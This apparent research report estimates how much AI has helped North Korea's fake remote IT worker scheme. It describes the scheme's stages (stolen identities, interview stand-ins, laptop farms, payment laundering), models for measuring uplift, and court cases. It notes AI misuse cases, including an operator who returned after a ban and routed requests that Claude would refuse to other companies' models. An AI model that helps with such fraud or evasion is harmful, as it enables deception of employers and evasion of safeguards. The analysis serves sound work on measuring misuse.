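# Measuring how much AI has helped state-run employment fraud

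## How the fake remote worker scheme operates

The North Korean IT worker scheme is a state-run programme that places software developers and other information technology (IT) workers in foreign companies under false identities. They work remotely, often for several employers at once, and most of their pay goes to the North Korean government. Thousands of people work in the scheme. UN sanctions forbid nearly all employment of North Koreans abroad, so a company that hires one may break the law without knowing it.

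### Who runs it and what the state gains

The 313 General Bureau sends out most of North Korea's overseas IT workers, according to *Guidance on the Democratic People's Republic of Korea Information Technology Workers* (2022), by the U.S. Departments of State and the Treasury and the FBI. The bureau is part of the Munitions Industry Department, the ruling-party body that controls arms research and production. The atomic energy ministry, the army and some education bodies also send out workers. The workers are mainly in China and Russia, with smaller groups in Africa and Southeast Asia and others in North Korea itself.

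*North Korean agents pretending to be IT guys* (Gerut, 2025), a *Fortune* investigation, describes men who live in groups of four or five, with monthly earnings quotas and a boss who reminds them to work at least 14 hours a day. Bada Nam of PSCORE, a South Korean organisation that works with North Korean refugees, told Gerut that men who miss their quotas face beatings or a forced return home, where they and their families may go to prison. Nam considers the men victims of forced labour as well as perpetrators of fraud.

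The scheme's main aim is to collect salaries. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of 11 countries that tracks sanctions evasion, estimates that a worker typically earns $3,500 to $10,000 a month, according to 38 North's commentary on the team's findings, *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025). The FBI, in *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), estimates that the North Korean government receives 85 to 90% of the revenue. An earlier UN panel, which Gerut cites, found that the highest earners may keep 30% of their pay and the lowest only 10%. The two estimates are compatible if most workers keep a share near the bottom of that range.

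Most workers must record their screens so that their superiors can track the day's work, and the FBI says that, as a result, they almost always take data out of the company. In a December 2024 indictment, the Justice Department alleged that workers at two North Korean-controlled firms also stole source code and threatened to leak it unless the employer paid. The FBI warned about this practice the next month in *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (2025). It told Gerut that attempts to steal data had become more common when employers discover and fire a worker.

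The monitoring team also links some IT workers to cryptocurrency thefts, including the theft of $62.5 million from the online game Munchables in 2024. A single worker at the top of the pay range the team gives would need about 520 years to earn that much. Thefts on that scale could make any estimate based on salaries far too low. However, 38 North objects to treating the workers as a branch of the country's hacking units. The Munchables thieves struggled to move the stolen funds, and their skills looked more like those of developers than of trained launderers. On this view, the scheme is mainly a business that sells labour, and theft is an occasional sideline. The security firm Nisos reached a similar conclusion in *People, Process, Personas* about the one cell it has tracked closely. The cell's members wanted jobs, and they avoided cybersecurity roles that might expose them.

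### The six stages of a placement

Each placement has six stages: identity, application, interview, device hosting, daily work and payment. The cell that Nisos tracked had an administrator, a manager, team leads and 22 operatives. Each operative ran between one and four personas, the fake employees companies believed they were dealing with.

State workers cannot do all of this themselves, so they pay facilitators, people outside the state team who lend an identity, host a laptop, appear on camera or move money. Only some facilitators know what they are part of. According to the FBI, the teams look for Americans under financial stress and have threatened some with violence to keep them working.

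Operatives first steal an identity, buy one from a broker, or rent one from a facilitator, then forge or alter documents to match. Nisos found that the cell it studied paid $20 to $200 per item for identity packages and accounts. Repeated details in the forgeries can expose a team. Adam Meyers of the security firm CrowdStrike told Axios for *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* (2025) that he had noticed the same tablecloth in the background of many of the fake ID photos. The identity's real owner can also report the fraud, for instance after receiving a tax form for a job they never held.

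Teams apply for jobs in bulk. In the Nisos cell, team leads set the priorities and operatives sent out tailored résumés under their personas. Some teams also hire freelancers to apply for them. Between December 2024 and September 2025, the cell submitted at least 166,893 applications and received at least 76 offers. This is roughly 2,200 applications per offer, and an average of about 28 applications per operative per day. The cell was already using AI to write its résumés, so these figures can't show how a team would have done without it, but they do show that a rejected application does a team little harm. The greater risk to a team at this stage is a pattern across applications, such as a phone number or reference that appears on several résumés, although a recruiter who sees only one of them will miss it.

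The person who takes the interview may not be the one who does the job. Trevor Hilligoss of the security firm SpyCloud Labs told Axios that members with very good English take the interviews and hand the job to a developer once the company makes an offer. Other teams hire a stand-in to attend an interview, meeting or identity check in place of the real worker. *Code Names, Fake Personas, and Iranian Recruits* (2026), from the security firm Flare, includes internal worksheets in which North Korean operators assign developers in Iran to answer calls as invented Americans. The operators reviewed recordings of failed interviews and coached the stand-ins for the next attempt.

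A stand-in can provide a suitable face and voice for the interview, but a different person then turns up for work. In several cases, hiring managers realised only weeks later that the new employee looked or behaved differently from the person they had interviewed. Physical checks are even harder to pass. One operator in Flare's worksheets expected to lose a job at a large telecommunications company because of a fingerprint test.

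After the offer, the employer ships a laptop, which goes to a laptop farm, a home or office where a facilitator keeps employer-issued laptops online so that workers abroad can operate them remotely. The facilitator connects the machine and sets up remote access, so the worker appears to the employer to be logging in from an ordinary address in the right country. Common warning signs are a late change of delivery address and remote-access software that the company did not install.

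A police raid on a laptop farm can end many jobs at once. The FBI reports that teams have responded by using more farms with fewer laptops in each. Seizures from two operations are consistent with this, though two are too few to establish a trend on their own. In July 2025, the FBI announced that searches of 21 premises had produced 137 laptops, between six and seven per site. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reported that raids on more than 40 homes in Texas in September 2026 produced 187 laptops and other devices, fewer than five per home.

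After the hire, someone must do the job well enough to keep it. Nisos saw three arrangements. The operative might pose as the employee and do the work, pose as the employee while a paid outsider did the work, or do the work while a facilitator in the United States posed as the employee, probably for half the pay. Some workers collect a few pay cheques before the employer dismisses them for poor work, while others become valued staff. When Google's investigators told one employer that it probably had a North Korean on its payroll, the employer replied, "that is my best guy." Teams running the scheme get into trouble when one person holds too many jobs and misses meetings, or when several people share one account and colleagues notice that the person seems to change with the time of day.

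The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), a joint warning with other governments, reports that many workers give the employer a third party's bank account to receive their pay. The account holder keeps a fee and sends the rest abroad. From there the money moves through Chinese front companies or cryptocurrency exchanges. A mismatch between the employee's and account holder's names can expose the arrangement, and banks and payment platforms close accounts often enough that teams must keep replacing them.

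Outsiders probably understand payment least of the six stages. 38 North criticizes the monitoring team for documenting many laundering methods without showing how they connect. This gap matters when estimating the regime's income, because the FBI's 85 to 90% is a share of the revenue workers generate, which may differ from the salary the employer pays. If a facilitator keeps half of a $120,000 salary and the state takes its share of the rest, the state receives $51,000 to $54,000. Applying the same percentage to the full salary would give $102,000 to $108,000.

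### The scheme before chatbots

Before it moved into software, North Korea earned foreign currency by sending workers abroad in construction, fishing and other trades. In 2018 the United States imposed sanctions on Yanbian Silverstar, a nominally Chinese technology firm that North Koreans managed and controlled. A UN expert panel first reported on the IT workers in 2019, and suspected that the Munitions Industry Department had sent at least 1,000 of them abroad by then. The pandemic opened far more jobs to people whom employers never met, and Michael Barnhart of the security firm DTEX Systems told Gerut that the scheme grew rapidly at that point.

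In May 2022, the U.S. Departments of State and the Treasury and the FBI reported "thousands" of workers in a joint advisory. The two figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because the first is a minimum for one department's workers overseas and the second covers every department and includes workers at home. OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT, the first chatbot to reach a mass public, until November 2022, so the advisory describes how the scheme worked without such tools.

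| Stage | What the agencies described in May 2022 |
|---|---|
| Identity | Stolen, bought or borrowed identities; documents altered with photo-editing software or by paid forgers |
| Application | Bids for freelance contracts from other people's accounts, with false work histories and reused templates |
| Interview | Text chat in preference to video calls; hired intermediaries for dealing with customers |
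| Device hosting | Remote control of an account holder's computer; requests to send laptops to unlisted addresses |
| Daily work | Genuine software development, some of it subcontracted to foreign freelancers |
| Payment | Digital payment services, virtual currency and transfers to bank accounts in China |

All six stages and the facilitators were already in place in 2022. At that time the teams mostly sought freelance contracts through online platforms, whereas the cases that now worry American companies often involve salaried staff with company laptops. The teams also avoided video, so the agencies advised employers to insist on video interviews. But in a May 2024 notice, the FBI warned that people in the United States were attending virtual interviews and meetings on the workers' behalf. The notice also listed help with buying access to AI models among the facilitators' services.

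Governments have kept issuing warnings. The Justice Department (2025) lists updated guidance from the United States and South Korea in October 2023 and from the FBI in May 2024 and January 2025, and two more alerts followed in July and October 2026. Employers have so become more alert as AI has improved, and the teams have had to adapt to both changes.

### Why the evidence is mostly about North Korea

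Many people lie to get remote jobs, but North Korea organises the fraud as a state operation. In October 2026 the FBI stated, based on several years of investigations, that North Korea is the only country to devote state-level resources and nationwide technical talent to infiltrating Western companies through employment fraud.

No credible accusation against a second state appears to have followed, and the earlier hints of one are weak. The law firm Skadden, in *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (2026), writes that fraudulent workers act for sanctioned regimes, "most often" North Korea, which allows for others. The most concrete case is in Axios' *Fake IT worker schemes expand beyond North Korea* (2024). HYPR, an identity-verification company, had hired a man who posed as an Eastern European engineer, and he left during onboarding after failing a facial recognition test. Axios interpreted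 this as a sign that others were copying North Korea's methods to spy or to finance their own governments, but it named no government, and everything HYPR observed would fit a private fraudster equally well. The Iranians in the worksheets Flare published are not evidence of an Iranian programme either, because North Korean teams had recruited them.

Operatives now use AI in most stages of the scheme, including writing résumés, getting through interviews and doing the work itself. But the FBI also reports that dozens of teams are hiring more outsiders, for a wider variety of tasks, than they used to, which would be surprising if AI had simply taken over the labour. This leaves open which stages AI has changed, and by how much.

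## Deciding what to measure and what to compare it with

Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with AI and what the same people would have achieved without it. An investigator may be able to count the jobs a team held while using a chatbot, but has to estimate how many it would have held without the chatbot.

Researchers who run controlled trials use "uplift" in much the same way. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe uplift studies as measuring how much AI changes people's performance relative to a counterfactual. They also call the term a misnomer, because some of these studies find no improvement. Others use the term more loosely. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the UK AI Safety Institute has applied it to bad actors attempting harmful tasks, while OpenAI has used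 it for the difference between one version of a model and the next.

### Use, reliance and growth

A team can use AI heavily and get little uplift from it. Suppose a team used to pay freelancers to write its résumés and now has a chatbot write all of them. If the old résumés got just as many interviews, AI has not gotten the team any more jobs and has only saved it the freelancers' fees.

Reliance is what a team would lose if its AI disappeared tomorrow. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) followed office workers through four days without language models, because only a sudden loss reveals how deeply people have built the tools into their work. This loss can be larger than the gain from adopting the AI. A team that dismissed its best English writer after adopting a chatbot would be worse off during an outage than before it had the chatbot, at least until it hired another writer.

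Growth since AI arrived is the easiest of these to mistake for uplift. If a team went from 10 jobs in 2021 to 30 in 2026 but would have reached 25 without AI, it grew threefold, and AI increased its 2026 total by a factor of 1.2.

### Anthropic's speed, scale and depth test

Some AI companies try to judge uplift in real operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is a threat report, meaning a company's account of misuse or attacks it has observed. The report defines uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI" and assesses it by speed, scale and depth. In employment fraud, speed could mean applications per day, scale the number of employers a team deceives, and depth how far a worker gets into one employer's systems.

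This is the right kind of comparison, but the definition doesn't specify what the actor would have used instead of AI, what unit to measure harm in, or how to combine the three dimensions when they give different results. It also equates extra harm with a "capability boost", but a capability boost doesn't always increase harm. A team that writes applications twice as fast does no more harm if it has nowhere to put another laptop.

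Anthropic seems to use more than one baseline in its case studies. It writes that lone operators ran campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier, which compares them with hired experts at a time when chatbots were already common. In a case involving bird flu research, it judged the uplift limited and lower than its more capable models would have given, so the baseline was partly another AI model.

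OpenAI has been more exact about biological and chemical weapons. The test in its *Preparedness Framework*, as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, is whether a model gives meaningful help compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach. The framework specifies the comparison but not how large an effect counts as "meaningful". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly criticizes a developer for basing thresholds on "material uplift" without giving a number.

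### A model of jobs held

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends deriving the idea of uplift from an explicit model of the risk. For the IT worker scheme, whose main aim is to collect salaries, a sensible outcome is the number of jobs a team holds at one time:

jobs held = applications per month × interview rate × offer rate × months kept

The interview rate is the share of applications that lead to an interview, and the offer rate is the share of interviews that lead to an offer. Multiplying the first three terms gives the number of new jobs per month, assuming the team accepts every offer. Multiplying that by the average length of a job gives the number of jobs the team holds at once, once it has kept up the same pace for long enough.

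The total can be lower than the product of the four terms because the workers can do only so many jobs and the facilitators can host only so many laptops. If either limit is below that product, that stage is the bottleneck and caps the whole scheme.

The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per month | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Interviews per month (3% of applications) | 60 | 120 |
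| Offer rate | 5% | 7.5% |
| Offers per month | 3 | 9 |
| Months each job lasts | 8 | 8 |
| Jobs held, no limit | 24 | 72 |
| Jobs held if workers can do only 40 | 24 | 40 |
| Jobs held if hosts can take only 30 laptops | 24 | 30 |

With no limit, AI triples the number of jobs. If the workers can hold only 40, the gain falls to 1.67 times, and if the hosts can take only 30 laptops, it falls to 1.25 times. The help AI gives with applications and interviews is identical in all three cases. (Without AI, this team gets one offer for every 667 applications. The cell that Nisos tracked needed about 2,200, so the example isn't a forecast.)

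A team stuck at 30 laptops can still save labour by using AI. Without AI it would have to send 2,500 applications a month to keep all 30 places filled, and with AI's higher offer rate it needs only about 1,670. This saved labour is part of the uplift, but a count of jobs doesn't include it. AI could also raise one of the limits, for example by letting the same workers do 60 jobs instead of 40. That would help a team with plenty of hosts a great deal, but it wouldn't help a team with only 30 laptops.

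The gains also multiply, so it is hard to divide the credit between stages. Doubling applications alone would add 24 jobs, and raising the offer rate alone would add 12. Together they add 48. The extra 12 jobs exist only because both changes happened, so there is no single correct way to say how much of the gain came from help with interviews.

The example assumes that the interview rate stays at 3% when the team sends twice as many applications. The rate may fall, since the extra applications may go to less suitable jobs or look alike to recruiters. If it fell to 2%, the team would hold 48 jobs and the uplift would be twofold.

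In a different kind of fraud, AI helped with some tasks but not others. Anthropic found a studio in China that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps. The studio still recruited people for live video calls, which the model could not perform, and mixed roughly one real person into the feed for every three AI personas. The supply of stand-ins may similarly limit a North Korean team if software can't yet replace them reliably.

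The closest published model to this one is about hacking. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) multiply the number of attackers by the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. They separate volume uplift (more attacks), efficacy uplift (a better chance of success) and target uplift (larger or better-defended victims). In the fraud model, applications correspond to volume and the interview and offer rates to efficacy, but there is no term for target uplift. If AI helps workers win better-paid jobs, or jobs with access to valuable data, the number of jobs will understate the gain, so an estimate of the regime's income also needs a term for what each job yields.

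Murray and colleagues consulted a panel of experts for only one scenario, and the experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attempts, than about probabilities of success. Quantities could also be the weak point in an estimate of the IT worker scheme, because the number of attempts enters at the first step and affects every later figure. The hacking figures don't apply to the scheme because they rest on tests of technical hacking skill. The researchers acknowledge that they had no benchmark for social engineering, the skill of deceiving people, which is most of what a fake candidate does in an interview.

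### The choice of baseline

"Without AI" could mean without any software help, with older tools such as machine translation, or with hired people. Paskov and colleagues found similar variety in controlled trials, where some comparison groups had only basic internet search and others could consult human experts. One researcher they interviewed pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before AI coding assistants arrived, so any measured benefit of an assistant is relative to autocomplete.

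The choice of baseline can affect the measured uplift more than AI does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a team could write 500 applications a month unaided, 2,000 with templates and machine translation, and 3,200 if it also hired freelancers. If it writes 4,000 with AI, the uplift is 8, 2 or 1.25 times, depending on the baseline.

The first baseline describes a scheme that never existed, since teams already relied on software and paid helpers before chatbots. The comparison with hired people is more realistic, but it needs a fixed budget, since a team with unlimited money could hire enough people to match almost any gain in applications. It also treats people and AI as alternatives, although the FBI's report that teams are hiring more outsiders suggests that they use both at some stages.

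The most defensible baseline is the same team today, with only the tools that existed before ChatGPT, and free to spend its AI budget on people instead. It has to be today's team rather than the 2022 team because employers have changed too. Suppose employers have become more alert, so the average job in the earlier example now lasts four months instead of eight. With AI and no limits, the team holds 36 jobs, only 1.5 times the 24 it held in 2022. But without AI it would now hold 12, so the uplift is still threefold.

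An AI company deciding whether to release a model may need a different baseline, which is everything else the public can already use, including rival chatbots. Compared with that baseline, a new model might add almost nothing even if AI as a whole had tripled the scheme's size. The baseline also rises every year. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed compared the danger to the boiling frog, since each small step looks harmless while the total change becomes large.

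### What else changed

Remote work made the scheme grow before chatbots existed, and a further rise in remote vacancies could have brought a team more jobs after 2022 without any help from AI. If companies call people back to the office, there are fewer remote jobs to win, which hides some of the uplift from AI.

Better detection shortens jobs, which reduces the number a team holds, but it also increases the number of known cases. More reporting increases that number too, even if the scheme hasn't changed. If the true number of placements stays the same but the share that reaches the public record rises from 5% to 10%, the count of known cases doubles. Each government warning gives employers a reason to look for North Korean workers and a way to label the cases they find.

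The North Korean government can also send more workers, and most of the resulting growth would not be uplift. However, if AI let the state use people whose English or programming had been too weak for the work, some of the extra jobs would count as uplift.

### Isolating the effect of AI

The simplest design compares the scheme before and after the release of a capable model, but every change described above can distort that comparison. The release date is also a poor guide to when the teams got access. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) lists China, Russia and North Korea among the countries where ChatGPT was not available, and most of the workers are in China and Russia. A narrow window around the release would exclude some of the other changes, but the number of jobs held changes slowly. In the invented example, the team would need eight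 months to go from 24 jobs to 72. The number of applications would change at once, so it is a better measure over a short period.

Comparing heavy users of AI with light users over the same months removes trends that affect both. But better-run teams may adopt AI sooner, and they would have won more jobs anyway.

The way an investigator decides who uses AI can also bias the result, and this has already caused a dispute about research on scientists. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) asked whether researchers post more papers after they start using language models. They dated each researcher's start from the first month in which software flagged one of their abstracts as AI-assisted. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that this rule produces an apparent rise even if AI has no effect. A researcher is more likely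 to be flagged in a month with many papers, and the months before the first flag tend to have fewer papers because none of those papers was flagged. They found the same pattern when they flagged papers at random and in data from before ChatGPT.

*A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026), the original authors' reply, accepts that the artefact is possible but argues that this doesn't prove AI had no effect. When they matched the rate of random flags to the detector's, the association was still substantially larger in the real data than with random flags. They had warned from the start against reading the size of the association as causal.

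Sorting fake job applicants by whether their résumés look AI-written creates the same problem. If a detector flagged 5% of résumés purely at random, a persona with 10 applications would have a 40% chance of at least one flag, and a persona with 100 would have a chance of more than 99%. The personas labeled "AI users" would tend to be those with the most applications, regardless of what AI did for them. Payment or login records from an AI company would be a safer way to determine when AI use began.

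Account bans look more promising, because the AI company chooses the moment and the team loses its tools suddenly. The best-studied parallel is Italy's block on ChatGPT in April 2023. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* compared more than 36,000 users of the code-hosting site GitHub in Italy and three neighbouring countries. It found no systematic effect on experienced programmers' overall output, though they did slightly less routine work. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce any output in the first two working days. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% in the first week of the same block.

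Two careful studies of a whole country disagree about the direction of an effect, so a handful of banned accounts is unlikely to settle it. In both studies, people could get around the block with virtual private networks, and Kreitmeir and Raschky note that other AI tools, including GitHub's own coding assistant, still worked. Criminals also adapt. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) reports that earlier police action against services that flood websites with traffic for a fee caused considerable declines, but these were often short-lived because customers moved to other services. When Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude, the operator returned within days, and the platform used other companies' models for requests that Claude would refuse.

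The change in a team's results after a ban therefore shows the effect of briefly losing one supplier, which is closer to reliance than to uplift. That loss may barely change the number of jobs the team holds. If the invented team, with no limits, returned to its old pace of hiring for a whole month, it would gain three jobs instead of nine and hold 66 instead of 72. Anthropic also shares what it learns with authorities and other companies when it disrupts an operation, so a team's results may worsen because employers were warned. And the accounts a company bans are the ones it noticed, which may belong to careless teams.

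Records from seized devices could come closest to providing the comparison needed to measure uplift. A team's worksheets may list failed applications as well as successful ones, and if they cover several years, they might show the same people before and after they adopted AI. But police obtain these records only from teams that were caught. Investigators would also have to establish when each person began using AI and allow for everything else that changed in those years.

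The jobs interrupted by a raid also tend to be longer than average. If half of a team's jobs last two months and half last 14, the average is eight. But on any given day, seven out of eight jobs in progress are the long ones, so the jobs a raid interrupts would have lasted 12.5 months on average. This can distort time to detection, which is how long a fraudulent worker stays employed before the employer or the authorities find out. If the older cases came mostly from raids and the newer ones from employers who dismissed someone within weeks, time to detection would seem to have fallen sharply even if nothing had changed.

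## What court records show about the scheme before and after AI

Court records are the best evidence of how well the scheme worked before chatbots, because prosecutors list the dates, employers and dollar amounts for particular operations. The records are much weaker evidence of what AI changed.

The reliability of a figure depends on the court document it comes from. An indictment contains allegations, and the law presumes the defendants innocent. A defendant who pleads guilty admits the core of the charge. By sentencing, prosecutors have had more time to add up the money.

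In one case, the figures barely changed between the charges and the sentencing. In the Justice Department's *Nine Charged with Alleged Scheme to Generate Revenue for North Korean Government* (June 2025), prosecutors alleged that Zhenxing Wang of New Jersey and others had used more than 80 stolen identities to get jobs at more than 100 companies, bringing in at least $5 million. The department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (April 2026) gave the same three figures after Zhenxing Wang and his co-conspirator Kejia Wang had pleaded guilty. Only the number of places searched had changed, from seven to eight.

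Press releases are easier to get than court filings, but they contain mistakes. In November 2025 the department wrote that Erick Prince, who ran a staffing company, had hosted laptops at homes in Florida, but in May 2026 it wrote that the homes were in New York.

In most of these cases, "revenue" means the pay that employers sent before facilitators took their share, so the regime received less. It also leaves out the victims' other losses. Matthew Knoot of Nashville helped deceive at least four employers, which paid over $250,000 in salaries and spent at least another $500,000 checking and repairing their systems.

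### Eight cases

Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm from her Arizona home and kept notes matching each machine to a company and a stolen identity. According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), the workers she helped got jobs at 309 American companies and defrauded two foreign ones. They also tried to get into two government agencies, mostly without success. Chapman pleaded guilty in February 2025, and a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison that July.

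The St. Louis indictment of December 2024 is unusual because it charges the North Koreans themselves. In the Justice Department's *Fourteen North Korean Nationals Indicted* (2024), prosecutors allege that two state-controlled firms employed at least 130 IT workers and generated at least $88 million in about six years. Managers told some workers to earn at least $10,000 a month.

Kejia Wang managed the American side of the New Jersey operation and supervised at least five facilitators. He was sentenced to 108 months in prison, and Zhenxing Wang to 92 months. Eight other defendants remain at large.

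Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, sold and rented out identities through a website. In the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme* (2026), prosecutors say he had up to 871 identities and that 40 companies hired his clients. Some of his clients were North Korean, but the department does not say that all of them were. He pleaded guilty in November 2025 and was sentenced to 60 months in prison.

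Three smaller cases are useful for comparison. Prince and Knoot each received 18 months, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* (May 2026). In November 2025, the department announced that three men in Georgia, one of them a serving soldier, had pleaded guilty that month to lending their identities to overseas workers and hosting laptops for them.

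The newest case is the October 2026 indictment of Michael Bostelle of Pennsylvania, Juan Pena Carrillo of Texas and 12 others. Otto (2026), in *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*, reports that prosecutors accuse Bostelle of lending his name and using a fraudulent driver's licence, and Pena of hosting laptops at home. A third American, Trey Nolte, allegedly kept about two dozen laptops online, but prosecutors have not charged him. Greig dates the scheme from 2019 to 2026, but the Justice Department's announcement, *Justice Department Announces Coordinated Actions to Combat North Korean Remote IT Worker Schemes* (2026), gives an end date of about July 2025.

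| Case | Legal status | Dates | Companies | Identities | Devices | Revenue | Revenue per company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia trio | Pleaded guilty | Sept 2019 – Nov 2022 | About 32 (inferred) | Their own 3 | Not stated | $1.28m | About $40,000 |
| Knoot | Sentenced | July 2022 – Aug 2023 | 4+ | 1 | Not stated | $250,000+ | $62,500 |
| Chapman | Pleaded guilty, sentenced | Oct 2020 – Oct 2023 | 311 | 68 | 90+ seized | $17m+ | $55,000 |
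| Didenko | Pleaded guilty, sentenced | 2021 – May 2024 | 40 | Up to 871 | Not stated | "Hundreds of thousands" | Under $25,000 |
| Prince and four others | Prince pleaded guilty, sentenced; others charged | Apr 2018 – Aug 2024 | 64+ | Not stated | Not stated | $943,069+ | $14,700 |
| Wang and Wang | Both pleaded guilty, sentenced; eight others charged | 2021 – Oct 2024 | 100+ | 80+ | 70+ seized | $5m+ | $50,000 |
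| St. Louis | 14 charged | About six years | "Numerous" | Not stated | Not stated | $88m+ | Unknown |
| Bostelle, Pena and 12 others | Charged | 2019 – July 2025 | 70+ | 25+ | About 24 hosted by Nolte | About $3m | $43,000 |

None of the announcements mentions a worker using AI. They mention AI only as the product of a Californian defence contractor from which a worker in the Wang scheme stole export-controlled data.

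The identity counts are the least comparable column. Chapman's workers got jobs at between four and five companies for every stolen identity, while Didenko held about 22 identities for every company that hired one of his clients. Didenko was a dealer in identities, and many of the 871 he held may never have gotten anyone a job.

### A baseline from the years before ChatGPT

The Georgia scheme ended in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. It is the only case in the table that ran almost entirely before capable chatbots. The department didn't publish a separate count of the companies involved, only a combined total of more than 136 for the Georgia, Didenko and Prince cases. Subtracting Didenko's 40 and Prince's 64 leaves about 32, if no company appears in two cases. That makes roughly $40,000 per company, and about $11,000 a month for each of the three identities.

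The St. Louis figures work out to a similar monthly amount. If 130 people worked for the full six years, $88 million is about $9,400 per worker per month, close to the $10,000 quota and near the top of the sanctions monitoring team's range. The true average could be higher if some workers stayed for only part of the period, or lower if there were many more than 130. Most of this income also came before ChatGPT's release. Prosecutors charged the six-year conspiracy in December 2024, so it must have begun by about the end of 2018, and at least two-thirds of it took place before the release.

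The same group's fake company websites suggest that the scheme needed little polish. Prosecutors noted that the sites contained nonsensical phrases, and the example they quoted looks like an English translation of the Latin filler text that web designers use as a placeholder. The group allegedly made $88 million with websites like these, so the better text a chatbot could have written in seconds may have helped it less than one might expect.

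Chapman's case allows a rough estimate of how long a job lasted. Her workers got jobs at 311 companies in about three years, or eight to nine new ones a month. Agents seized more than 90 laptops from her house in October 2023. If each laptop was being used for a current job at a different company, and the pace of hiring was steady, the average job lasted a little over ten months and paid about $5,300 a month. If half of the laptops were from jobs that had ended, the average was about five months at $10,600. Chapman had also shipped 49 laptops and other devices abroad, and any still in use would raise the estimate of job length. A baseline of five to ten months per job is therefore reasonable for this scheme, though it is based on a single search.

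The facilitators were already doing varied work by then. Two of the Georgia men took drug tests on behalf of overseas workers, and prosecutors allege that the St. Louis group paid Americans to attend interviews and work meetings. In October 2026 the FBI described appearing on camera and taking urine tests as part of an "expanding range of services" that workers buy. Neither service is new, though the range may well be expanding.

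### Why revenue per company says little about AI

Chapman's scheme earned about $55,000 per company, and Bostelle and Pena's allegedly earned about $43,000, some 22% less. This difference may not reflect the effect of AI. If the first case could be treated as before AI and the second as after it, the drop would suggest that AI either did nothing for the workers or helped them less than better detection hurt them.

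The dates don't support that comparison. About 30% of Chapman's scheme came after ChatGPT's release, and between 40% and 47% of Bostelle and Pena's did, depending on the month in 2019 when it began. If AI had doubled revenue per company from the day ChatGPT came out, and the two schemes were otherwise identical and spread their hiring evenly over time, Bostelle and Pena's would have brought in only 8 to 13% more revenue per company than Chapman's. The figures in the table vary more than fourfold between cases, so even a doubling would be impossible to detect.

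Most of that variation has ordinary causes. Revenue per company is roughly monthly pay times the number of months the worker stays. At $8,000 a month, the gap between Chapman and the newer case equals about six weeks of work. Freelance contracts instead of salaried jobs could explain that gap, as could employers who had read more government warnings.

An average can also hide a few high-paying jobs. The average in the Prince case was $14,700 per company. But according to Candid.Technology's *US DOJ indicts 5 for fake IT worker scheme*, prosecutors traced at least $866,255 to ten of the 64 companies, or nearly $87,000 each. If the later total of $943,069 covers the same jobs, the other 54 companies paid about $1,400 each, which looks more like the pay of a worker dismissed within two weeks. Payments in Bostelle and Pena's case may be uneven too, since Pena allegedly received about $190,000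 from five employers, an average of $38,000 each.

Theft distorts the average even more. HR Dive reports that in June 2025 prosecutors charged four North Koreans with stealing cryptocurrency worth more than $900,000 from two companies. That is more than $450,000 per company, so including the case in the average would greatly overstate how well the workers did their jobs.

Even with perfect data, revenue per company would be a poor measure of uplift, because it can fall when AI helps. Suppose a team has jobs at ten companies that bring in $55,000 each, then uses AI to get shorter jobs at ten more companies that bring in $31,000 each. Its revenue per company falls to $43,000, while its total income rises by 56%.

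Chapman's scheme made about $5.7 million a year, the Wangs' about $1.3 million, and Bostelle and Pena's less than $500,000. Annual revenue would include the extra jobs, but these figures mostly reflect how many workers and facilitators prosecutors put into one case. The IRS calls Chapman's scheme one of the largest that the Justice Department has charged.

### Fewer laptops at each address

The number of devices per address has fallen in each successive set of searches.

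| Search | Addresses | Devices seized | Devices per address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman's house, October 2023 | 1 | 90+ laptops | 90+ |
| Wang case, October 2024 | 8 | 70+ laptops and remote-access devices | About 9 |
| 14 states, June 2025 | 21 | 137 laptops | 6.5 |
| Texas, September 2026 | 40+ | 187 laptops and remote-access devices | Under 4.7 |

Fortune (2025) mentions raids on 29 farms that the authorities announced in June 2025. This total seems to combine the 21 searches of that month with the eight from the Wang case, so it isn't a further data point.

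The FBI says teams now use more facilitators and smaller farms because of raids and better detection. At the Texas average, hosting Chapman's 90 laptops would take about 20 homes. A chatbot can't receive a parcel or keep a laptop plugged in, so if the FBI is right, each job now requires more human help with hosting devices.

The figures fit this explanation but don't prove it. Chapman's house was one exceptionally large farm, while the Texas figure is an average that could include a large farm and dozens of tiny ones. Small farms also existed in 2022 and 2023, when Knoot's homes in Nashville served as few as four companies. The FBI may have become better at finding them. CrowdStrike helped with the Texas operation, and a company that monitors many customers' networks can notice a home with only two or three suspicious machines.

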